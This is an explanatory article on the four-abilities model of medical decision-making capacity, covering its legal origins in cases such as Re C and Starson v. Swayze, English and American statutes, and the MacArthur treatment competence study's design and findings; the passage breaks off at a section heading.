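# The four-abilities model of decision-making capacity and the instruments that assess it

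## What a capacity assessment decides and what the four abilities are

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular medical decision for oneself, such as whether to accept an operation or join a drug trial. In many Western jurisdictions, the law presumes that adults have it. A clinician assesses a patient when something casts doubt on that presumption, often confusion in a patient who faces a serious choice. The assessment determines whether the patient makes the decision, even one that others think foolish, or someone else makes it for them.

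The four-abilities model is the most influential account of what capacity consists of. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, the psychologist Thomas Grisso and colleagues developed it from the late 1980s onwards. Under this model, a person can make a medical decision if they can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason with it and express a choice. In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, Appelbaum and Grisso (1988) presented these abilities as skills that the legal standards for competence already included.

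### Informed consent and the two errors

The need for such a test is fairly recent. Before the 1960s, doctors largely decided for their patients and often did not tell them what illness they had. *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (Appel, 2024) describes a 1961 survey in which nearly 90 percent of American physicians often or always kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient. In an identical survey in 1979, nearly all physicians shared the diagnosis.

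The old practice was replaced by informed consent, the moral and legal requirement that doctors obtain a patient's agreement before they treat. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, explains that the doctor must disclose the appropriate information, the patient must be competent, and the choice must be voluntary. Disclosure typically covers the patient's condition, the nature and purpose of the treatment, and the risks and benefits of the treatment and its alternatives, including no treatment. One argument for leaving the choice to patients is that they know more than their doctors about what they themselves care about, even though doctors know more about medicine. Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso (1996), in *Constructing Competence*, add that choosing for oneself has value of its own, even when an outside expert would choose better.

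None of this works for a patient who cannot choose. That inability is easy to recognize in unconscious people, infants and people in the last stages of dementia, but harder to judge in people who have only some of an ordinary adult's mental abilities, or have them only faintly. An assessor can mistakenly take the decision away from someone able to make it, who then loses control over their own life, or leave it with someone unable to make it and abandon that person to likely harm. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (2023), regards the two mistakes as equally terrible. Guarding against one tends to make the other more likely, because a stricter test protects more people who are unable to decide but also overrides more people who are able to. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of doctors who assess patients on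 general hospital wards, one psychiatrist described wanting neither to coerce people nor to lose a life through a wrong judgment.

Writers also disagree about whether to call what they assess "competence" or "capacity". Berg and colleagues use "competence" for a court's finding and "capacity" for a clinician's, and Appel insists on the same division. In Britain, people who distinguish the words at all tend to use them the other way round. Appelbaum treats them as synonyms because neither lawyers nor doctors keep to the distinction consistently. The distinction would make little practical difference anyway. Sending every doubtful patient to a judge would probably bring hospitals and courts to a halt, so a doctor's finding usually has the same practical effect as a ruling unless somebody challenges it. For medical decisions, then, either word can mean having enough of the relevant mental abilities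 to make the decision oneself.

### The four abilities in one patient

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and has a narrowed heart valve. Her surgeon recommends an operation to replace it. He tells her that without the operation she will grow more breathless and probably die within a few years. The operation usually goes well but could cause a stroke or kill her. Tablets would ease her symptoms but leave the valve as it is.

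The ability to express a choice is the least mental of the four. Suppose Ruth understands what the surgeon says, believes it and weighs it up, but then a stroke leaves her awake and thinking but unable to speak, write or signal with an eyelid. Nobody can act on her decision. A patient who talks freely can also lack this ability. If Ruth wants the operation every morning and refuses it every evening, her team can't schedule it. A single change of mind doesn't suggest incapacity, but Appelbaum counts frequent reversals as a possible sign of it when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. Berg and colleagues observe that testing this ability alone would give the greatest protection to people's right to decide, but would also find that a number of patients with very poor decision-making have capacity.

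Understanding means grasping the disclosed facts well enough to restate them in one's own words. The assessor asks Ruth to explain what is wrong with her heart, what the surgeon proposes, what might go wrong and what else she could do. She has to use her own words because she might repeat the surgeon's from memory without following them. Suppose dementia has weakened her understanding. She agrees that she is ill and that the surgeon means to treat her, and she says she wants to get back to her husband quickly. She chooses the operation because she thinks it is an injection that will have her home by evening. Her choice is clear and follows from what she believes, but she still misunderstands the operation however often the surgeon explains it. A failure of understanding is harder to isolate than a failure of the other abilities, because people cannot believe a fact about themselves that they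 have not grasped, so a severe enough failure will also impair appreciation. Berg and colleagues note that courts and legislatures that require appreciation mostly require understanding as well.

In the model, appreciation means believing that the disclosed facts apply to oneself, though some writers want the word to cover much more. Suppose Ruth accurately restates everything she was told about heart surgery, including the chance of a stroke. She refuses it because she believes that the scans show another woman's heart, that the staff swap the pictures at night to fill their beds, and that her own heart is sound. Her reasoning is not at fault, since refusing heart surgery is sensible for someone with a sound heart, but she lacks appreciation because she does not believe the facts apply to her.

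An assessor who asks only about the medical facts will miss a patient's failure to apply them to himself. Appel gives the example of a patient who agrees that antibiotics can cure bacterial pneumonia but believes a magical forcefield makes them unnecessary for him, and who never mentions the forcefield unless somebody asks about his own case. The sample questions in Appelbaum's article include one about the patient's own illness, "What do you believe is wrong with your health now?" A patient does not fail just by disagreeing with the doctor. He can reject the label of schizophrenia and still pass if he accepts that he hears voices and needs medicine to stop them. Someone who trusts prayer over surgery for settled religious reasons does not fail either, so the assessor has to distinguish religious belief from delusion, which can be difficult.

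Reasoning is using the information to compare the options and their consequences in light of what one cares about. Suppose Ruth knows the facts and accepts that they apply to her. She says she wants above all to see her granddaughter finish school in five years and that the operation gives her the best chance of it, so she will refuse it. When the assessor presses her, she repeats this argument and mentions no fear of a stroke or dislike of hospitals. If she instead refused because she would rather have two quiet years at home than risk a stroke, there would be nothing wrong with her reasoning, though plenty of people would choose differently. Berg and colleagues would let a patient argue from any premises, even false ones, provided the conclusion follows. Hawkins remarks that assessors set this requirement so low that many philosophers would hardly recognise it as a test of reasoning.

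### Concept, standards and instruments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, an entry by Hawkins and the philosopher Louis Charland, separates debates about capacity into three levels: the concept, the standards, and the instruments. Debates about the concept concern the purpose of sorting patients by capacity. Debates about standards concern what a person must be able to do to count as having capacity, and the four abilities are an answer. Instruments are the tests clinicians use to find out whether a patient meets the standards. The most widely used is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview that rates all four abilities for a treatment decision.

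Separating the standards for capacity from their measurement helps show what a disagreement is about. Suppose a clinician gives Ruth the MacCAT-T interview and reports that she has capacity, and a colleague objects. The colleague may think that the clinician ran the interview badly, or that even a well-run interview measures appreciation poorly. Or the colleague may accept that Ruth has all four abilities in full but still deny that Ruth can decide, because she thinks the four leave something out, perhaps the effect of despair. Better measurement could resolve the first two objections but not the third, which is about the standards.

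Instruments can also test the same standard in quite different ways. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a systematic review, found that some instruments test appreciation by whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments, others by whether patients can anticipate the consequences of a decision, and several by both. If Ruth admits that she has a bad valve but cannot picture what refusing treatment would lead to, she might do well on one instrument and badly on another.

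### Five working principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists five assumptions that almost everyone who works on capacity accepts. These assumptions limit what a standard or an instrument may look like.

Most ordinary adults must count as having capacity most of the time. People are free to make most of the choices in their lives, including harmful ones, and a theory of capacity that held patients to a much higher standard would be unacceptable for that reason alone. The model therefore requires little reasoning ability, because a demanding test of logic might disqualify the majority. Hawkins accepts that, as a result, people with capacity will sometimes make choices that they regret by their own standards.

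Capacity is relative to one decision at one time. Ruth may be able to choose between two painkillers but not to decide about her valve, or she may be able to decide about her valve at ten in the morning but not at noon, when a sedative has taken hold. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* (2023), explain that abilities in general vary in this way, because what a person can do depends on how hard the task is and on the circumstances in which they attempt it. Clinicians once accepted the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test that asks patients where they are and has them count back from 100 in sevens, as a test of capacity. Most now think it too general, since it contains nothing about the decision at hand. Participants in *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* described colleagues who still treat capacity as a single trait that a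 client has or lacks. Because capacity varies with time and circumstances, people should be assessed at their best, and Appelbaum advises clinicians to evaluate a patient at two different times, where they can, before making a finding of incompetence.

A capacity assessment ends in a yes or no. Ruth can understand her operation a little or a great deal, but she either has the authority to refuse it or does not, so someone has to set a threshold. Some writers would raise that threshold as the decision gets riskier, while others object, often because they consider this paternalistic. In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) counted 22 of 41 publications in favour of a rising threshold.

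Under value neutrality, an assessor must not find Ruth incapable merely because her values or her choice are unusual. Doctors used to take a patient's refusal of treatment they thought beneficial as proof that the patient could not decide. But someone can refuse a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds, or prefer death to continuing long-term dialysis with no prospect of a transplant, without any defect in their thinking. The usual way to apply the principle is to judge only how the patient reached the decision, though this approach is disputed.

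The assessor also may not decide the matter on the basis of a diagnosis. If Ruth had schizophrenia or early dementia, that would be a reason to look closely, but the assessor would still have to show that the illness undermines an ability she needs for this decision. Value neutrality and independence from diagnosis rule out the two quickest ways to reach a verdict, looking at what the patient wants and looking at her chart, so the assessor has to talk to her about the decision. The four-abilities model sets out what to discuss without referring to values or diagnoses, and Hawkins thinks this easy fit with both requirements is part of why the model became so influential.

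### What follows from a finding of incapacity

Unless the case is urgent, the clinician's next step is to try to restore the patient's capacity. Appelbaum lists fever, lack of oxygen and sedation among the causes of incapacity that doctors may be able to remove. More teaching can improve a patient's understanding, and a trusted friend in the room may calm a patient who is too frightened to absorb information. If Ruth still cannot decide, an advance directive, a document she wrote while she had capacity, may state her choice or name someone to make it. Otherwise, doctors usually turn to the family, and many American states fix the order, generally with the spouse first, then adult children. In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient on the presumption that a reasonable person would have consented.

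A finding of incapacity gives the final decision to somebody else, but Ruth's wishes still matter, and the finding alone is not a reason to operate against her will. Treatment may fail if she will not cooperate, and if doctors force her once, she may not come back when she next needs care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's argument that many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things after they have lost the understanding and reasoning they would need to pursue them. She would have carers help these patients pursue what they value now, within reason, before falling back on an old directive.

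### Capacity and autonomy

Clinicians and lawyers developed the notion of capacity largely without using philosophical theories of autonomy. Those theories were too abstract to guide a bedside test, and typically so demanding that a great many everyday decisions would not count as autonomous, meaning truly self-governed. Whether a person with capacity makes autonomous decisions therefore remains an open question.

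A person can have capacity and still not make an autonomous decision. Suppose Ruth passes on all four abilities, but her son tells her that he will never visit again unless she has the operation, and she signs the consent form. She still has capacity, but coercion has compromised her autonomy. This is why Berg and colleagues call the abilities behind capacity necessary but not always sufficient for an autonomous decision, and why informed consent lists voluntariness as a separate requirement.

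Fogal and Schwan also argue that two patients can differ in capacity even when their decisions are equally autonomous. They imagine two patients with an infected toe, the same moderate paranoia and the same decisional abilities, who both refuse amputation. Refusal would very likely lead to death for the first and a further, treatable infection for the second. If the threshold for capacity rises with risk, the first patient may lack capacity while the second has it. Yet their abilities are identical, so it is hard to see how one refusal could be more autonomous than the other. This argument does not apply if the threshold is fixed. But then either both patients have capacity or neither does, and Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule the first patient's refusal and respect the second's.

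## Court decisions and statutes behind the four abilities

Appelbaum and Grisso started with what American judges and legislatures already required of patients who wanted to decide for themselves, and sorted those requirements into types, rather than starting from a theory of autonomy.

### From five tests to four abilities

Roth, Meisel and Lidz (1977), in *Tests of competency to consent to treatment*, described five tests then in use. The first required only that the patient show a choice. The others were whether the choice had a reasonable outcome, whether it rested on rational reasons, whether the patient was able to understand, and whether the patient actually did understand. These tests can give different results for the same patient. Someone who refuses a safe and effective operation without giving a reason has shown a choice, but its outcome may look unreasonable. Roth and his colleagues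 found that the circumstances of a case determined which tests people stressed and which they played down. This is worrying because assessors who can choose the test can partly determine the result.

*Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* keeps the tests of choice and understanding almost unchanged. It replaces "rational reasons" with the ability to reason, which a patient can have even if nobody else finds their reasons good. It adds appreciation, which was not a separate test among the five, and drops the test of a reasonable outcome. Berg and colleagues explain that people tend to judge whether a choice is reasonable by comparing it with what most patients choose, so the test disadvantages patients with unpopular wishes and favours accepting treatment.

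Berg and colleagues reviewed American cases and statutes to show that all four abilities already appeared in them. Understanding was the most common requirement. Courts and legislatures required reasoning least often and never on its own, since a patient can reason logically from a misunderstanding.

Two rulings show why it helps to distinguish understanding from appreciation. In *In re Roe* (1992), the highest court in Massachusetts found a man with schizophrenia incompetent to refuse antipsychotic medication. He understood the risks of taking it, but he denied that he was mentally ill and so did not appreciate the risks of refusing it. In *In re Virgil D.* (1994), a Wisconsin court applied a statute that asked whether the patient could express an understanding of the treatment's advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. That patient also denied having any illness, but the court held that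 the denial was irrelevant.

Other legal texts are harder to match to one of the four abilities. Colorado's statute required the ability to make "responsible decisions", which could mean appreciating one's illness, reasoning properly or choosing what most people would choose. Courts also tailor their tests to the facts of each case, so a court that does not mention reasoning in one judgment may have required it of a different patient.

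A review of this kind can establish which abilities courts and legislatures require of patients, but not whether a person needs those abilities in order to decide, because the legal requirements could be wrong. Berg and colleagues concede that naming the legal standards gives no firm basis for choosing among them or for setting how much of an ability is enough. They still hold that anyone who departs from the law's list must justify doing so. That is reasonable advice for a legislature that wants consistent law, but it is a weak argument about what deciding involves.

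### *Re C*: a refusal of amputation

The best-known English case concerned a 68-year-old man identified as C. According to University Hospital Southampton, he stabbed his wife in 1962 and received a seven-year sentence. In prison, doctors diagnosed him with schizophrenia. He had grandiose delusions when he moved to Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, where he was still a patient thirty years later.

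The Independent's *Law Report* (1993) states that C developed gangrene in his right foot in September 1993. Doctors expected him to die unless they amputated the leg below the knee, and they put his chance of surviving with more conservative treatment at no better than 15 per cent. Amputation itself carried a 15 per cent risk of death. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. He accepted the conservative treatment and it worked, but the gangrene could return and the hospital would not rule out amputation, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

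Mr Justice Thorpe divided such a decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to arrive at a choice. The law presumed that C could decide unless it was shown that his illness left him without a sufficient understanding of the amputation's nature, purpose and effects, and nobody had shown this. Schizophrenia impaired his general capacity, but Thorpe was satisfied that C had understood and retained what the doctors told him, believed it in his own way and reached a clear choice. The injunction barred any future amputation without C's written consent. 4PB's *Re C refusal of medical treatment* records that it also applied to any other hospital he might move to.

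Thorpe's stages come close to three of the four abilities. Taking in the information is understanding plus memory, and weighing it is reasoning. Believing it is very close to appreciation, because the information C had to believe was about his own foot. C's ability to express a choice, the fourth ability, was never in doubt.

American judges had reasoned similarly about delusions. In *In re Milton* (1987), an Ohio woman with uterine cancer refused treatment because she believed in faith healing. She also had the delusion that a well-known faith healer was her husband. The court held that her faith was separate from her delusion, and Berg and colleagues point out that she accepted that she was ill and would probably die untreated. Like C, she had a serious delusion but still understood the consequences of her refusal.

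C was right about his foot. The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no* reports that he later moved to a psychiatric hostel and lived there with both legs until he died. But whether he survived is not evidence of whether he had capacity.

### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

After later cases refined the test in *Re C*, Parliament put a test of capacity into statute for England and Wales in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under the Act, people cannot make a decision for themselves if they are unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. One inability is enough, but an impairment of the mind or brain must cause it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it concerns how a person makes the decision. A person needs to retain the information only long enough to decide.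 The inability to communicate is a residual category meant mainly for some people with locked-in syndrome, and it doesn't include anyone who can blink yes or no.

Understanding and communicating have obvious counterparts in the four-abilities model, and using or weighing information resembles reasoning. Appreciation has no clear counterpart in the Act. The Act does not contain Thorpe's word "believe", and its drafters deliberately left out "appreciation" because they foresaw complications. Ruth, the invented heart patient who can repeat every fact about her operation but thinks the scans show another woman's heart, does not clearly lack any of the abilities the Act lists.

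Berg and colleagues raised this objection in 1996 to a version of the test that the Law Commission, the official law reform body, had proposed in 1995. They cited a Minnesota man who refused treatment for schizophrenia because he believed that he was not mentally ill and that his brain had been "blackened". He might understand the information and reason from it logically. The Commission had intended two parts of its test, understanding information and using it, to each cover whether a patient sees that the facts apply to him. Berg and colleagues thought this overlap would confuse assessors in cases like his.

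English judges have often looked for appreciation when assessing capacity. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) covers 131 published judgments that gave reasons for a finding on capacity. They came from the Court of Protection, the specialist court created by the Mental Capacity Act 2005, and from appeals against its rulings. The researchers sorted 1,416 passages into nine kinds of reason. Two of them coded a sample separately and reached a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Appreciation was the most common reason both overall, with 608 passages, and for every diagnosis.

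The judges did not agree on where appreciation belonged in the Act. When they tied a reason about appreciation to the statute, they cited understanding 60 per cent of the time and using or weighing 51 per cent, sometimes naming both. Across all nine kinds of reason, 42 per cent of passages named no part of the test. Kane and colleagues therefore regard equating the Act with the four abilities as conjecture.

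*Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, argues that the four abilities can be matched to the Act's criteria. It would limit "understand" to grasping information intellectually and put appreciation under "use or weigh". Ruth would then pass on understanding but fail on using the information. The paper argues that this division leaves no inability uncovered, and that much of the overlap in the judgments comes from loose phrasing, as when a judge writes "understand and retain" as a set expression. This is a good proposal for tidying up the law, but it doesn't describe how judges had been using the Act.

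Even on this reading the match is imperfect, because "use or weigh" covers more than appreciation and reasoning. Judges also treat people as unable to use or weigh information when they decide on impulse or cannot give weight to something that matters, as with a patient whose compulsion to avoid calories overrode everything else. Constantly changing preferences are another mismatch, because the four-abilities model treats them as a failure to express a choice, whereas the English judges tied them to communicating and to using or weighing equally often.

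Unlike the English statute, the Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016 explicitly requires a person to "appreciate the relevance" of the information as well as use or weigh it. The consultation document stressed the importance of this addition, which suggests that legislators doubted that the English wording covered appreciation, though drafters also sometimes spell out what they think is already implied.

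For many patients, a judge will reach the same conclusion about capacity whichever part of the test they cite. *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) describes LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and diabetes who had severe gangrene in her fingers and toes. She asked her doctors to delay surgery because she believed the dead tissue was dirt that she could wash off. She lacked capacity under the Act, and the court authorised the operation. Unlike C, who knew that he had gangrene and that it might kill him, LE did not believe she had it. In the four-abilities model, she lacked appreciation.

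The English judgments are an unusually rich source, but they are not a representative sample of the court's cases. The court publishes only a small share, chiefly those about serious medical treatment, where people live and deprivation of liberty. Expert witnesses supplied reasons in 89 per cent of the judgments that Kane and colleagues studied, and judges who heard expert evidence nearly always accepted at least some of it. The judgments therefore largely reflect what psychiatrists tell courts to look for. They rarely include scores from structured interviews. *The Use of Neuroscience and Psychological Measurement in England's Court of Protection* found that a MacArthur-type tool featured only once in the cases it examined.

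### *Starson v. Swayze*: being able to appreciate

Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, passed in 1996, requires two abilities. A person must be able to understand the information relevant to the decision and able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. The Supreme Court of Canada's leading judgment on this test, *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), depended on the meaning of the word "able".

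Physicists who admired Scott Starson's work let him call himself a professor, though he had no university post, and in 1991 he published a paper with one of them on "discrete anti-gravity". He had been in and out of psychiatric hospitals since 1985, usually with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. A court found him not criminally responsible for making death threats, and a review board ordered him detained for a year. His doctors proposed antipsychotics, mood stabilisers and other drugs, but Starson refused them. Earlier drugs had dulled his thinking and stopped him doing physics, and he said that being made normal would be worse than death.

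Starson's doctors found him incapable, and Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board agreed. The board, a tribunal made up in this case of a psychiatrist, a lawyer and a member of the community, concluded that he was in "almost total" denial of his illness and did not appreciate the consequences of refusing treatment. Two lower courts overturned that finding, and the Supreme Court upheld their decisions by six votes to three.

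Justice Major, writing for the majority, had no doubt that Starson could understand the information. On appreciation, he held that a patient need not accept the diagnosis or even call the condition an illness, but must be able to recognise that the condition may affect him. Starson admitted to manic symptoms and wanted to stay in hospital for therapy.

Major then separated actual appreciation from the ability to appreciate. An assessor should begin with what the patient actually appreciates, since a patient who shows appreciation has the ability. A patient who does not show it may still have the ability, so the assessor has to find out why; the doctor may never have given him the information, for example. Only a failure caused by the mental disorder would justify a finding of incapacity. The Board had faulted Starson for not appreciating that refusing treatment might count against him at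 later hearings about his detention, but neither psychiatrist who testified had discussed this with him. No one at the hearing had asked him whether he realised that his condition might worsen.

Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, accepted that the test concerns ability but disagreed about the evidence. She argued that what a person says and does is the main guide to what he is able to do, and that Starson's psychiatrists had tried to discuss the drugs with him. He had cut them off, saying that medication had no benefits and that refusing it carried no risk. One of them testified that Starson could not be engaged in any discussion of mental illness as it applied to him. McLachlin thought the Board could reasonably conclude from this that he was unable to appreciate his position.

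The majority's rule works well when nobody has told the patient the relevant information. It is less helpful when the patient has heard the information and rejects it, because inability and stubborn disagreement can look alike, and the nine judges disagreed on that point after reading the same transcript.

Ontario's two abilities also correspond only loosely to the model's four. Major read "appreciate" as applying the information to one's own circumstances and weighing the foreseeable risks and benefits, which combines the model's appreciation with much of its reasoning. The French version of the provision, as quoted by the Supreme Court of Canada, uses *évaluer* (to evaluate) for "appreciate". A patient who accepts that she is ill but cannot compare her options therefore has appreciation under the model but may lack it in Ontario. The provision does not mention communicating a choice.

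### What American statutes require

In the United States, legislatures have taken over much of the work of defining capacity. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (Appel, 2023) traces the first attempt at a statutory definition to Idaho in 1977, which required only that a patient have sufficient "intelligence and awareness". Most states followed from the 1990s onwards. By 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia defined capacity for medical decisions by statute, some of them only for advance directives.

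By Appel's count, ten of these 42 definitions include at least three of the four abilities, 23 include two, six include one and three include none. Communicating a choice is the most common ability, appearing in 30 definitions. In the wording that Appel reproduces, 28 definitions mention the patient's ability to understand or comprehend, and 16 use the word "appreciate".

Reasoning is again the least often required, though the totals are best taken as approximate because they depend on how one reads the statutes. Appel names only South Carolina and Utah as requiring it explicitly. Yet Maryland's statute requires a "rational evaluation" of burdens, risks and benefits, the same phrase as Utah's, and Indiana's test is whether the patient can weigh information and make a "reasoned" decision. Appel also treats New Jersey's requirement of an "informed decision" as implicitly requiring reasoning,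 but does not list New York, whose statute uses the same words.

Many of these statutes are not independent endorsements of the model. Appel finds the influence of Appelbaum and Grisso "readily apparent" in a 1993 model law that several states adopted or adapted. A statute written after 1988 may include the four abilities because its drafters had read about them. The older rulings are better evidence that the law already required these abilities. In *Lane v. Candura* (1978), for instance, a Massachusetts court let a woman refuse the amputation of a gangrenous leg because she accurately believed that she had gangrene and would probably die without surgery.

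Writing the abilities into statute also makes them harder to revise. Appel considered a reform under which doctors would respect a choice that fits the patient's long-held values, even if the patient could no longer understand the risks or reason about them. Doctors in 19 states could adopt it without new legislation, but the other 31 states and the District of Columbia would have to change their laws first.

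## The MacArthur study comparing patients with matched controls

Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, tested 249 hospital patients and 249 people who were not ill to find out how many patients lack the abilities that statutes and rulings require, and whether someone who lacks one usually lacks the others too. The MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded the study. According to the foundation's *Research Network on Mental Health & the Law*, the researchers wanted to know which people with mental disorders are competent to make which decisions. American courts were already debating whether psychiatric patients should have the same right to refuse treatment as everyone else, and much of the debate relied on assumptions about how impaired such patients are.

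### Who took part

The patients came from hospitals in Worcester, Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Seventy-five had schizophrenia, which disturbs thinking and contact with reality, 92 had major depression, and 82 had ischemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart. According to Berg and colleagues, the researchers chose heart patients because heart disease, like the two mental illnesses, often puts people in hospital, tends to last for years and usually requires medication, yet neither the disease nor its treatment typically clouds thinking. If the heart patients had done as badly as the psychiatric patients, the likely cause would have been illness or the hospital stay rather than mental disorder.

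The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race, within five years in age and two years in schooling, whose best job had been at a similar level. They recruited these controls through newspaper advertisements and notices in places such as barber shops, churches and homeless shelters, and tested some of them in fast-food restaurant booths. The matching was important because four in five of the schizophrenia patients came from the two lowest socioeconomic levels, and poorer, less educated people tended to score lower on understanding, regardless of how severe their illness was.

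The researchers saw patients within two weeks of admission, on average after three to six days. Most psychiatric patients were already taking medication by then, but for many it had not had time to reduce their symptoms much. Patients also often have to decide about treatment during this period.

The sample leaves out many of the most disturbed patients. Doctors asked the researchers not to approach 1 to 20 per cent of admissions, depending on the hospital, often because the patients seemed too ill to take part. Other patients went home before anyone could approach them, and 15 to 20 per cent of those approached declined. The study tested 24 per cent of the schizophrenia patients admitted during the period, 28 per cent of those with depression and 12 per cent of those with heart disease. The people tested resembled all admissions in age, sex and race, but the researchers had no way to compare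 how ill they were. Grisso and Appelbaum conclude that their figures probably understate impairment, by an amount they cannot estimate.

The researchers excluded 32 per cent of the heart patients who had agreed to take part, because a screening interview could not rule out depression or, less often, schizophrenia. This was necessary to isolate the effect of mental illness, but it probably made the heart group perform better than patients on an ordinary cardiac ward would.

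### Three instruments and one extra question

Understanding Treatment Disclosures tested whether people could understand what they were told. The interviewer presented five paragraphs, aloud and in writing, in language suited to an American thirteen-year-old. They covered the disorder, a treatment, its benefits, its risks, and an alternative treatment with its own benefits and risks. The patient restated the paragraphs after hearing all five. The interviewer then presented them again one at a time, and after each one the patient restated it and then judged whether further statements matched its content. Each of these three tasks was scored from 0 to 10.

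Perceptions of Disorder tested appreciation with two sets of three questions, each set scored from 0 to 6. The first set covered whether patients acknowledged their symptoms, the severity of those symptoms, and their diagnosis. The second covered whether they thought treatment could help their condition, whether one particular treatment could help, and how likely they were to improve without any. Researchers checked the answers about symptoms against the hospital chart and a psychiatric rating, so patients didn't lose points for denying undocumented symptoms.

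The instrument also allowed for patients who had a sensible reason to doubt a treatment. If a patient said that no drug could help because he was too ill, the interviewer asked him to imagine one that had helped 90 per cent of people with problems as serious as his, and then asked whether it might be better than no treatment. He got no credit only if he still saw no possible benefit. Whether he would take the drug did not affect his score.

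Thinking Rationally About Treatment tested reasoning. In the first part, researchers described another person with the patient's disorder and three possible treatments, then asked which treatment the patient would recommend and why. They gave credit for seeking more information, thinking about consequences, comparing treatments, considering all the options, and working out how a treatment might affect daily life. A second part tested whether people could apply preferences consistently, rank amounts (if A is larger than B and B larger than C, which is largest?) and compare probabilities. The full test had eight parts and a maximum score of 19. For much of the analysis, the researchers used six parts that were more consistent with one another than the full eight and had a maximum score of 14.

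False beliefs did not lower anyone's reasoning score. Berg and colleagues give the example of a patient who refuses a treatment because he thinks it will make him microscopically small. He does badly on appreciation but reasons well.

The question about which treatment to recommend also tested the ability to express a choice. People scored 2 for choosing, less for wavering and 0 for failing to choose. Only 5 per cent scored 0, usually because they were extremely ambivalent. The figure was 2.7 per cent for the schizophrenia patients, 7.6 per cent for the depressed patients and 3.7 per cent for the heart patients, but 12.2 per cent for the healthy people matched to the schizophrenia patients. None of the differences between patients and controls was statistically significant, but it is odd that healthy people failed a test of capacity more often than patients with schizophrenia. Advising a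 stranger in a story also differs from deciding on one's own treatment, and some of the healthy people may have been unwilling to advise a stranger.

The ten research assistants who did the testing knew which group each person was in, so their expectations could have influenced the results. Berg and colleagues argue that any such effect was probably small, because the wording and scoring rules were fixed and each site mainly handled one diagnosis. Some assistants marked parts of the reasoning test inconsistently, and an experienced scorer re-marked every copy.

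### How the groups scored

The table gives average scores, with the matched controls in brackets. The understanding scores come from the stage when people restated one paragraph at a time. In the last two rows, "failed to acknowledge" means that a patient scored 3 or lower out of 6.

| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 10 | 6.18 (8.40) | 8.01 (8.72) | 8.35 (8.08) |
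| Reasoning, out of 14 | 7.86 (10.57) | 10.01 (10.97) | 10.81 (10.86) |
| Failed to acknowledge their disorder | 34.7% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Failed to acknowledge the value of treatment | 13.0% | 14.1% | 0% |

Heart patients did about as well as their controls on both understanding and reasoning. Depressed patients did slightly worse than their controls, and patients with schizophrenia did much worse. A minority with very low scores pulled down the schizophrenia average, so it misrepresents the typical patient. Most patients with schizophrenia did no worse on any given measure than other patients and healthy people.

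Going through the information again in small pieces helped every group. Schizophrenia patients averaged 4.74 after hearing all five paragraphs together and 6.18 after going through them again one by one. Their controls gained more, from 6.09 to 8.40, so the gap widened. Because every participant did the two stages in the same order, we cannot tell whether the repetition or the smaller pieces helped. A patient who cannot restate an explanation the first time may manage it the second time, though the most disturbed patients benefited little. Even when they only had to recognise whether a statement matched what they had been told, 31 per cent of the schizophrenia patients scored 5 or lower, compared with 5 per cent of the depressed patients and 2 per cent of the heart patients.

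On reasoning, the schizophrenia patients did worse than their controls on six of the eight parts, and the depressed patients did worse than theirs on four. The schizophrenia patients had particular trouble with probabilities, with 42.7 per cent in the lowest scoring band, against 10.7 per cent of their controls. These healthy controls did not reason especially well either. A third were in the lowest band for comparing treatments, and 36 per cent for seeking information. These results support keeping the reasoning requirement low.

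The two psychiatric groups were about equally likely to deny that treatment could help, but for different reasons. Patients with schizophrenia most often believed that the treatment, especially medication, was meant to harm them. Depressed patients most often thought they were "too sick" for anything to work. A depressed patient who thinks this can accept that she is ill and that her doctors mean well, but she may be wrong about her own prospects. That mistake is harder to spot than a belief that medication is meant to do harm.

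The question about a drug that helps 90 per cent of people may miss some of these patients. Someone can agree that such a drug would be worth trying, and get credit for agreeing, while still feeling certain that no real drug will ever help her. In their systematic review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) suspect that measurement problems of some kind affect the low rates of impairment that studies report in depression.

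In the schizophrenia group, thought disorder was associated with poor understanding. Of the 20 patients who understood least, 65 per cent had markedly disorganised thinking, compared with 15 per cent of the 20 who understood most. In the depression group, the severity of depression had almost no relation to understanding. Reasoning scores rose with verbal ability in both groups. Appreciation scores had no significant correlation with symptoms, verbal ability, social class or past admissions in either group, although patients who denied having schizophrenia had disorganised thinking more often than those who fully acknowledged it. A clinician therefore cannot infer much about a patient's appreciation from how clearly the patient thinks and speaks.

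### Who was impaired, and on which ability

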